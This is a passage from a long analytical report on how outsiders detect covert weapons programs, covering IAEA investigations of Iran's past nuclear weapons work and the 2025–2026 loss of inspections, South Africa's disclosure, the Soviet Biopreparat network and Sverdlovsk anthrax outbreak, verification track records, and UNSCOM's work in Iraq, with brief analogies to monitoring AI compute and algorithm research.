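In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of paper files and discs, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented publicly in April. The files and discs contained photographs, correspondence and plans from the AMAD Plan, including one for an initial five weapons. Israel initially chose what to publish, but Albright and colleagues write that the IAEA now has the entire archive and can compare it with its own information.

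The IAEA reviewed its file in 2018 and 2019 and began asking Iran about four places. The dispute had been about whether documents were authentic, and the archive helped inspectors check the claims on the ground. Inspectors visited an open-air store at Turquzabad in 2019, and a former pilot plant at Varamin and an explosives testing site at Marivan in 2020. According to a statement from the IAEA (2025), they found man-made uranium particles at all three sites, although Iran had tried to clean the sites up. Iran had cleared Varamin in 2004, so the particles there had survived for sixteen years.

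The Lavisan-Shian site had been cleared too thoroughly for sampling. In January 2022 the IAEA nonetheless told Iran it had assessed that people there had processed undeclared natural uranium at least twice. The agency then stopped pursuing the matter, telling its members that further efforts were unlikely to succeed because it was not getting the information it needed (IAEA, 2025).

The agency's board asked in November 2024 for a full account of these questions, which the agency supplied the following May as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, it concluded, had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, as Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) set out. Albright and colleagues draw out several details:

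- Iran had carried out a number of explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 and planned a further one. The agency does not know whether that test took place.
- A Tehran laboratory had made about 10 kilograms of uranium metal without declaring it. The agency cannot tell whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared material or still has it somewhere.
- Iran had kept equipment or material from the program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Satellite images showed containers coming and going, but the agency does not know where the contents are now.

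The tests at Marivan do not fit well with the IAEA's 2015 description, in which nothing had gone beyond studies and the acquisition of skills. Albright and colleagues object to the word "structured", which they think misleadingly suggests that the work ended in 2003. In their view, Iran carried on with a smaller and better hidden effort, which is a stronger claim than the IAEA has made.

Iran denied diverting nuclear material and blamed the contamination on sabotage. Sabotage could in principle explain the particles, but not why Iran demolished part of the Marivan site soon after the IAEA asked to see it. Iran also accused the agency of reopening the weaponization inquiry closed in 2015. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* rejects this accusation. The agency was tracing nuclear material, which is its job, and the traces happened to be at sites where Iran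 had worked on weapons. If those sites had never held any uranium, the agency would have had much less physical evidence and a much weaker legal basis for investigating.

### The June 2025 strikes and the loss of inspections

By the spring of 2025, the IAEA could describe Iran's weapons work in 2003 in some detail. Governments wanted to know about Iran's current activities, on which the United States and Israel disagreed. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. In June, President Donald Trump responded that she was wrong (Roll Call, 2026).

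Israeli officials argued that Iran had advanced toward a weapon. According to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog*, Netanyahu's office read the IAEA's report as evidence that Iran remained determined to complete a weapons program, and added that only countries actively pursuing weapons enrich uranium as far as Iran had. But the weapons work the IAEA described was more than twenty years old. The enrichment was recent and alarming, though it did not by itself show that Iran had resumed work on a weapon. Israel has published far less about any renewed design work than about the AMAD Plan.

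On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June. Israel attacked that morning, and the visit never happened. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what happened next. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A September agreement on how to resume inspections lasted until November, when Iran declared it void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have had no access throughout this period to the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because Iran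 closed the workshops that make them to inspectors in February 2021.

In late 2026 inspectors can establish very little about Iran's nuclear program. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. When the war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it holds nuclear material. For sites they cannot visit, inspectors rely mainly on commercial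 satellite imagery. Early in 2026 it showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what they were carrying.

Intelligence agencies have other sources, but their public statements are not much more certain. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reports Gabbard's written testimony from March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays press accounts that by July Israel had tracked centrifuges moving to Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex. Some American officials thought Iran was only trying to protect the centrifuges from American strikes.

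The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information on the program, and Iran has complained to the IAEA about the offer, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The size of the reward suggests how much Washington still wants human sources. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack. Even if Iran relents, the success of monitoring will depend on how much access inspectors get, former officials told Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*.

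### South Africa

South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built its weapons, so it had no duty to open its enrichment plant to inspectors. Outsiders knew about the plant, and many assumed it could supply the material for a bomb. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and American images confirmed the finding. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments.

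The desert test site was detected before South Africa had finished its first weapon. A test site is one of the few distinctive things a weapons program may need, and shafts in an empty desert are hard to mistake for anything else. But after giving up the test, South Africa built six weapons and most of a seventh, and foreign governments did not know how many it had. It dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors had been checking its uranium for more than a year when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

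The IAEA then examined the program, finishing the main part of the work within months, and found nothing to contradict de Klerk's account. South Africa had destroyed most of its design documents, but it still had the enriched uranium and the plant's operating records, and its staff were willing to talk. Inspectors could calculate how much enriched uranium the plant should have made and compare that with what was there. Iran's program never produced a weapon, yet investigators still cannot fully account for it, even with a stolen archive. South Africa's technical evidence was not especially good, and most of the difference comes from its cooperation.

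### Detecting work and judging intent

The evidence about Iran's weapons work improved with time. Documents turned up, particles remained where they had fallen, and one find helped investigators interpret another. Judgments about Iran's intent have not improved in the same way, because a handful of people can decide to build a weapon in a conversation, and a government may prefer not to decide at all. The 2007 estimate allowed for that second possibility when it described Iran as keeping the option open.

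Gabbard's testimony and Israel's warnings could both have been right, because they were partly about different things. Gabbard was describing whether the supreme leader had given an order to build a bomb, while the Israelis were describing how close Iran had come to being able to build one. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Fox News that analysts do the public a disservice when they fail to connect Iran's capability with its strategy and intention. He has a point, since a country does not lightly spend so much on uranium for which it has no obvious civilian use. But a state might collect such uranium either because it wants a bomb or because it wants others to believe it could quickly build one.

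Intent can also change faster than anyone can collect evidence about it. Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, died in the February 2026 strikes. By July, American intelligence believed that his son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted a nuclear warhead, according to Ynet's account of a New York Times report. The officials who described this assessment cautioned that it drew heavily on statements and conversations from before the war, and Mojtaba had not spoken in public since. An accurate judgment of the father's intent in March 2025 was therefore of little use a year later, whereas the IAEA's findings about Marivan are still as reliable as when it made them.

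### Is it enough to watch the material?

Some analysts and officials respond that outsiders can live with uncertainty about weaponization as long as they watch the fissile material, because a design is harmless without it. Inspectors can weigh, seal and count uranium and plutonium, but checking for design work would require endless searches of military sites and laboratories. They conclude that a state gains little from a secret design team if monitors can reliably detect a diversion of material, or a rush to enrich, early enough for governments to react.

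The 2015 agreement with Iran rested largely on this reasoning. Its limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, with inspectors watching the whole supply chain. The agreement also banned some kinds of weapon design work, but its negotiators did not insist that Iran fully disclose its past work. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said in June 2015 that the United States was not fixated on making Iran account for that work and cared more about what came next. History gives the argument some support. Baker notes that older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but that each of the weapons programs involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

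An AI monitor who followed the same reasoning would watch compute but not algorithm research. But algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, whereas better design can reduce the fissile material a bomb needs only within physical limits.

In Iran the approach worked until June 2025. The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran pointed out in its reply to the May report that its stockpile was fully under the agency's monitoring, but within weeks it no longer was. In September 2026 the UK, France, Germany and the United States complained in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the agency had "lost all visibility" of the stockpile for over a year. Inspectors knew at once that they had lost track of the uranium, which is a warning of a kind, but they could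 not tell whether it was under rubble or in a workshop.

Once a state has a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, most of its remaining work is the kind outsiders are least able to observe. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American intelligence put Iran nine months from a weapon before the June 2025 war and a year from one afterwards. The estimate grew by only three months even though bombing had destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant known to be running, so enrichment was evidently no longer Iran's main constraint. How quickly Iran could finish a weapon depends partly on what its designers learned under the AMAD Plan and whether they still have the notes, which inspectors can't determine by measuring uranium stocks.

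## The case history of Biopreparat

Inspectors could count Iran's uranium even while governments argued over its design work. Biological weapons need no comparably scarce material, so a state can hide most of the program by disguising the purpose of its laboratories. The Soviet Union did this on a huge scale with Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that it founded in 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat officially developed biotechnology for medicine and industry, but most of its work was for biological weapons.

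### A military program with a civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In 1969 the United States renounced its own, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets dropped both provisions from the final text. He writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty.

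*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the expansion partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov probably concluded that only the promise of new weapons would bring in enough money to catch up. Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had really ended its own biological weapons program.

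Through a double agent, the FBI and the US Army told Soviet intelligence that a secret American biological weapons program was continuing, until other officials found out in 1971 and ended the deception. Leitenberg found no sign that it influenced the Soviet decision about its own program. The American program did not exist and Soviet intelligence never found it, but the KGB kept telling weapons scientists about it at compulsory briefings. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew it was not real.

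Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how large the Soviet program was, because its official records are still secret and most of what historians know comes from former Biopreparat staff. In their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas put the total at about 65,000 people. In *Nuclear Blindness*, Davis estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, with another 15,000 people in the military's own institutes. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson (2025) counts just under 40 Biopreparat facilities and estimates that about 30,000 of their staff worked on weapons, along with 15,000 military personnel and about 10,000 people in agricultural institutes. The estimates probably differ partly over whom to count, since some sites were workshops or garages and others did make medicines and veterinary products,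 partly for export.

The military institutes were older and answered to the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff. Biopreparat officially belonged to a civilian ministry, but the same directorate funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work, and a general ran it. Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

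The weapons program also drew in existing civilian bodies, such as the anti-plague system, a public health agency that protected the country from dangerous infections. According to Zilinskas's *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, the agency began leading research on defence against biological attack in the 1960s and had taken on tasks for the offensive program by the mid-1970s. A foreigner could have correctly described it as a public health agency and still missed its weapons work.

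### Western suspicions before 1979

Western agencies had suspected particular military sites for decades. One was Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet Union tested biological weapons in the open air. German intelligence files from the Second World War pointed to the island as a test site, and American overhead images from 1957 showed what looked like a military facility there. But in a 1965 report that Smithson cites, American analysts declined to classify it as a biological test site because the test grids were small and unlike those at known American and Soviet proving grounds, the island had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away. As with Iraq's old-fashioned enrichment method, the analysts failed to recognize what they saw because they expected something different.

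In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was researching biological weapons but was sceptical of their value. It also expected political considerations to weigh heavily against the Soviets using them first. After the United States gave up its own biological weapons that year, Western governments largely stopped looking for Soviet ones. Davis describes them closing intelligence desks and cutting budgets while their specialists retired or moved to other work.

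Biopreparat was founded and grew in the 1970s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on the Soviet program in those years "meager and often of dubious value", as quoted in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The first public report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. CIA analysts writing that month knew of a suspected biological warfare installation in the city but thought the evidence too weak to blame it for the deaths (report summarised in Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

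More detailed stories followed in early 1980, and analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The agencies had held this evidence for months without recognising its importance.

American agencies gave their conclusions in March 1980 in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They blamed an accident at the compound, which they had "long" suspected of weapons research. They thought it highly probable that the compound still had an active program, partly because so many deaths seemed to imply a larger release than vaccine work or other peaceful research could explain. The State Department dissented in part, accepting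 that the accident involved weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence of current production.

The agencies were right about the accident, but their assessment covered only one military compound and left out the much larger civilian network.

### Why tainted meat was a plausible explanation

Soviet officials falsely blamed the deaths on meat from infected animals, though some facts supported the story. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals did die of it south of the city that spring. Soviet medical and veterinary journals published accounts of the outbreak. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented 96 human cases in the United States. They described 79 as intestinal infections, 64 of them fatal, and the other 17 as skin infections, none fatal.

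Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, was among those who found this plausible. The CIA had asked him to review its evidence, and Wampler and Blanton record several reasons for his doubts:

- The CIA's information came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors.
- An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.
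- To explain why people kept dying for nearly two months, American analysts supposed that later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle, but Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in their reports.

The outbreak's long duration was hard to reconcile with the American account, because specialists then thought that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about six days. The US government also had little credibility on the subject. The Reagan administration was accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including Meselson, eventually found unsubstantiated. Other scientists pointed out that even an accidental release from a military laboratory would not prove a treaty violation, since the treaty allows defensive research.

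In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. His doubts about the American case were reasonable, but Soviet officials had chosen most of the medical evidence that supported their explanation. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, and the government would not let independent investigators into the city.

### How investigators traced the source

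Meselson kept asking to visit, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993. The team did not have the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the epidemic from the evidence that remained. The Russian government had compiled a list of 68 dead to compensate their families. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, along with preserved tissue that showed the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team copied names from gravestones and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, as well as survivors or their families. It gathered data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

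The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and then mapped where they had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Five patients who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area had attended reserve training at an army base next to the compound, starting on Monday 2 April. Farther out, sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound.

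Weather records from the city's airport showed that, between the start of the reserve training and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April. It seldom did so again that month. The team concluded that the bacteria had escaped from the compound that day. Some victims fell ill weeks later. This incubation period was much longer than the accepted estimate for humans but consistent with earlier experiments on animals, so infected meat was not needed to explain any of the cases.

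Meselson and colleagues had shown where the bacteria came from, but they could not determine what the compound had been using them for. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount small enough to be consistent with defensive research. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, and a veteran American weapons scientist said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower estimate. Smithson, drawing partly on former Soviet insiders, puts the release at about 100 grams. If Meselson and colleagues were right, the agencies had reached a correct conclusion in 1980 partly because they overestimated the release.

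### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

During the 1980s, American analysts identified at least seven military facilities in the program and learned of a secret council that supervised it. They also inferred from published Soviet research that scientists were trying to genetically alter microbes for use as weapons. These judgments were broadly right but persuaded few people. Doug MacEachin, who headed arms control work at the CIA, later said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence.

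In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and began to describe the whole network. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal documents that show how Soviet officials reacted. In December they decided to keep up the cover story about Sverdlovsk. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's past statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

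The American and British ambassadors delivered a private protest on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between that month and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the program, without success. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew it did, although Soviet military officials were also lying to him about it. Even a Western spy with access to Gorbachev's papers might therefore have passed on false information.

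The Soviet leadership eventually agreed to visits, hoping to calm Western suspicions, and a joint British and American team first entered Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Staff had memorised cover stories and hidden whatever incriminating equipment they could move, but they could not hide the buildings. The visitors saw test chambers, fortified structures and much stricter containment than the work described to them required, and concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting some of the research. Hoffman reports that the first visits deepened the visitors' suspicions. According to Smithson, Western experts visited seven Soviet facilities in 1991, 1993 and 1994.

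These visits were far weaker than the inspections in Iraq, where teams could in principle go anywhere, but they still produced useful evidence, partly because the experts could compare what they saw with Pasechnik's account. Inspections of biological sites can be useful even though a single piece of equipment, such as a fermenter, may be ambiguous. It is harder to explain why a supposedly civilian institute needs a chamber for testing explosions.

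### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's account

In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had deceived him about it. He told President George H. W. Bush in February that an accident at a military facility had caused the outbreak, and he said so publicly in May. In September a deputy foreign minister said that the offensive program had run from 1946 until March 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik's defection.

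Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States later in 1992. Pasechnik had directed one institute, whereas Alibek was one of the few people with information about the entire program, including its production capacity and the military's plans for using the weapons. His account and visits to former production sites showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem.

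Some of Alibek's claims are doubtful. The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce in a year, though Western visitors later found very large capacity at the plants. Alibek also described long-range missiles armed with biological weapons, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed such a system. As with the defectors from Iraq, outsiders needed other evidence to tell which details to believe, and they will need it to judge what AI insiders report.

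### Did Biopreparat evade detection?

Biopreparat partly evaded detection. Western agencies suspected the Sverdlovsk compound before 1979 and other military sites soon afterwards. In 1986 the DIA publicly declared that the size and scope of Soviet biological work went beyond any reasonable peaceful or protective purpose. The Soviet Union had therefore failed to hide that it had a weapons program. But until Pasechnik defected, some fifteen years after Biopreparat's founding, Western governments did not understand how large the program was, how it was organised, or how much of it was inside civilian institutes.

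The most obvious reason is the civilian cover, which let an institute appear on a map, publish papers and sell medicines without revealing its main purpose. Satellite images helped little. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union built a huge plant after the Sverdlovsk accident, the bunkers were recognisable, but the other buildings showed no outward sign of the production lines inside. American officials did not learn the full extent of the operation until a team visited in 1995. Published research was also ambiguous, as the Defense Intelligence Agency conceded.

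Even the people inside usually knew only a small part of the program. According to Smithson, new scientists typically believed that they had taken ordinary research jobs, though unusual security and a ban on talking to neighbouring laboratories made many of them suspicious. Scientists cleared to the next level of secrecy were told that their work was for defence against American weapons. Those at the level above that learned that it was offensive, and only those at the highest level were told how some of the projects fitted together. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 employees, some 30 people had clearance to know its offensive purpose. Most employees could therefore have told a foreign government very little for certain. Reaching one was also hard, because the KGB watched them constantly and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad.

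With no inspectors under the treaty, Soviet officials could answer any accusation before 1991 with a denial that nobody was able to check.

The last reason is what Davis calls "nuclear blindness", the belief among analysts and the governments they served that only the size of the explosion matters. Many officials thought that biological weapons were uncontrollable and of little military use, and that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads would not bother with them. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. The attitude outlasted the Soviet Union. Serguei Popov, a leading Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, said that American intelligence officers did not question him until eight years after he arrived. Even then they asked mainly whether weapons or expertise might spread from the old facilities, and showed little interest in his past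 work.

These factors reinforced one another, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Analysts who expected to find nothing had little reason to search a civilian industry. But American agencies looked harder after 1979 and still failed to grasp the scale of Biopreparat. This suggests that cover and secrecy protected it more than inattention did, although inattention probably set the West back several years. Secret algorithm research could stay hidden in the same way, even if outsiders knew where it was done and who worked there.

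### The sites that remain closed

Biopreparat and the agricultural institutes converted to civilian work with American and European money, and foreign partners gained enough access to confirm the change. The three main military laboratories, at Kirov, Sergiev Posad near Moscow, and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), never opened to foreign visitors. Russia had promised access to its military sites in a joint statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program.

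In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether offensive work continued at the three laboratories. He and Zilinskas had earlier said that Russia might have kept parts of the old program, or that the situation could be "better than might be feared". By 2016 Zilinskas was more worried, partly because Vladimir Putin had spoken in 2012 of developing weapons based on new technologies, including genetics. Smithson reports that Russia has since spent billions renovating the military sites.

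The US government publishes its view of other countries' compliance each year in the Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). For many years the department only questioned Russia's compliance, but in 2021 it asserted that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program.

The most recent public evidence concerns Sergiev Posad, where the Soviet military once worked on smallpox and Ebola. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published an analysis of satellite images showing major construction at the site, summarised in the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*. The newspaper counted ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Work apparently began in the months after Russia's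 failed attempt to take Kyiv in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* that the images are consistent with a high-containment laboratory, designed for very dangerous microbes.

The Geopost relays an accusation that Russia is "extensively modernizing Soviet-era biological warfare infrastructure" at the site. Russia denies this, and the head of the site has described the facility as part of the country's biological defence system. Vaccine research also needs such laboratories, so pictures of the buildings cannot settle the dispute.

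## Detection records and official inquiries: missed programs and false alarms

Single cases show how a program was discovered, but they are a poor guide to how often outsiders judge such programs correctly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials' judgment, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. Nobody can tell from that one battle whether the general judged badly or was unlucky, so researchers have to compare many forecasts with what happened. Several researchers have done this for nuclear programs. Known biological programs are too few for a similar count, but official inquiries into the Iraqi case explain in detail how analysts came to believe in a biological program that did not exist.

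### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed three kinds of arms control agreement to see how often monitoring had missed a serious violation. In each kind, the strongest widely used monitoring system has had no known major failure. For nonproliferation agreements, that system combines ordinary IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol. The main treaties limiting American and Russian missiles relied on satellites, exchanged data and on-site inspections. For test bans, the system is an international network of about 300 stations that detect shock waves and airborne particles from explosions.

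Ordinary safeguards without the protocol had a worse record. They missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which adds North Korea to these six. Inspectors caught only North Korea's false account early. But in about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under full safeguards. Inspections seem to have deterred cheating at declared plants, and the states that wanted to cheat built secret ones.

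A perfect detection record means little if it rests on few cases. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program with the protocol in effect, and inspectors did discover that it had undeclared nuclear activities. But a system that caught only half of all violations would have an even chance of a perfect record after one violation. The test-ban network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. If it had only an even chance of detecting each one, the chance of detecting all six would be 1 in 64, so its record is much better evidence. Its task is also easier, because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else.

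The record of the missile treaties falls in between. Among those with extensive inspections, Baker found one accusation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, though the timing makes this uncertain.

### How accurate were the intelligence estimates?

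The IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, so the accuracy of those tips matters too, but researchers disagree about how accurate they are. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the United States overestimated the program in nine of them. An early paper from the project, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates. It attributed this mainly to policy, because analysts' conclusions tended to follow the position their government had already taken. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a journal article on the subject, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

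Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports nearly the opposite after comparing how well American, British, West German and East German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the German ones were wrong half the time. Most mistakes were underestimates, which had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Bollfrass treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

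Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery compared countries that were thought to have sought a bomb, which are the difficult cases. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, and an agency that reports every few years that some country is not building a bomb will easily collect many correct answers, because few countries build one. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had built plants capable of making fissile material by 2012, but only 10 had acquired weapons. An analyst who predicted a bomb wherever there was a suitable plant would have been wrong in about two thirds of cases.

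The same caution applies to judgments of intent. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller and colleagues (2021) checked about 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy was very poor in the late 1950s and high in the 1960s, an improvement they attribute to learning from early failures. This record is more encouraging than the long argument over Iran's intentions, but it covers only one decade.

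It can also be hard to say which estimates were wrong. In 2010 Montgomery included North Korea among the overestimates and thought American claims about a centrifuge program there looked dubious. That November North Korea showed Hecker a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. The program was real, though the earlier warnings may have exaggerated its progress.

Bollfrass also found that the agencies' estimates were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if inspectors only checked accounts at open plants. The estimates were less accurate for programs that imported a lot, which is surprising because shipments leave records. Large and complex programs were harder to assess than small ones. Large plants can still be easier to notice, because noticing a program and judging its progress are different tasks. American and British intelligence had watched A. Q. Khan since he began importing,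 but still underestimated how quickly Pakistan was advancing.

### Programs that nobody found

All these counts leave out any program that stayed secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset contains 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. They recorded a plant as covert if it at first existed without the international community's knowledge, and found that 21 of the 31 countries in the dataset had built at least one covert plant. But they included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed that it existed. The dataset therefore contains only covert plants that were eventually exposed, and can't be used to estimate what share of covert plants outsiders detect. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that some plants may be missing, and think these would most likely be recent ones in countries already under suspicion.

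Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed hidden permanently. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and both depend on others knowing about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil and Libya.

These are good reasons, but they apply mostly to programs that succeed, since a state that did some design work and then stopped has nothing to boast about. They are also weaker for biological weapons, because a treaty bans those outright and a state gains little prestige by admitting it has them. In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz describes legal, moral and strategic reasons for such states to hide both the existence of a program and what it can do. Biopreparat became public because people defected and then the Soviet Union collapsed. If neither had happened,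 it might well be missing from the record today.

Selection also skews the record of false alarms. Intelligence agencies usually form and drop mistaken suspicions about a country in secret, so outsiders hear about a false alarm mainly when a government acts on it. Legislative inquiries and journalists then examine the failure at length, as Good Authority points out, while an agency's routine competent work prompts no inquiry.

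### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq was the subject of both a missed program and a false alarm, twelve years apart. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear program. American intelligence had struggled to assess Iraq's biological work before the war. After the war, Iraq admitted only to a small amount of defensive research.

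The inspectors learned more by looking at imports. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of nutrient medium for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programs, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. In 1996 UNSCOM had the main production plant demolished, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed factory.

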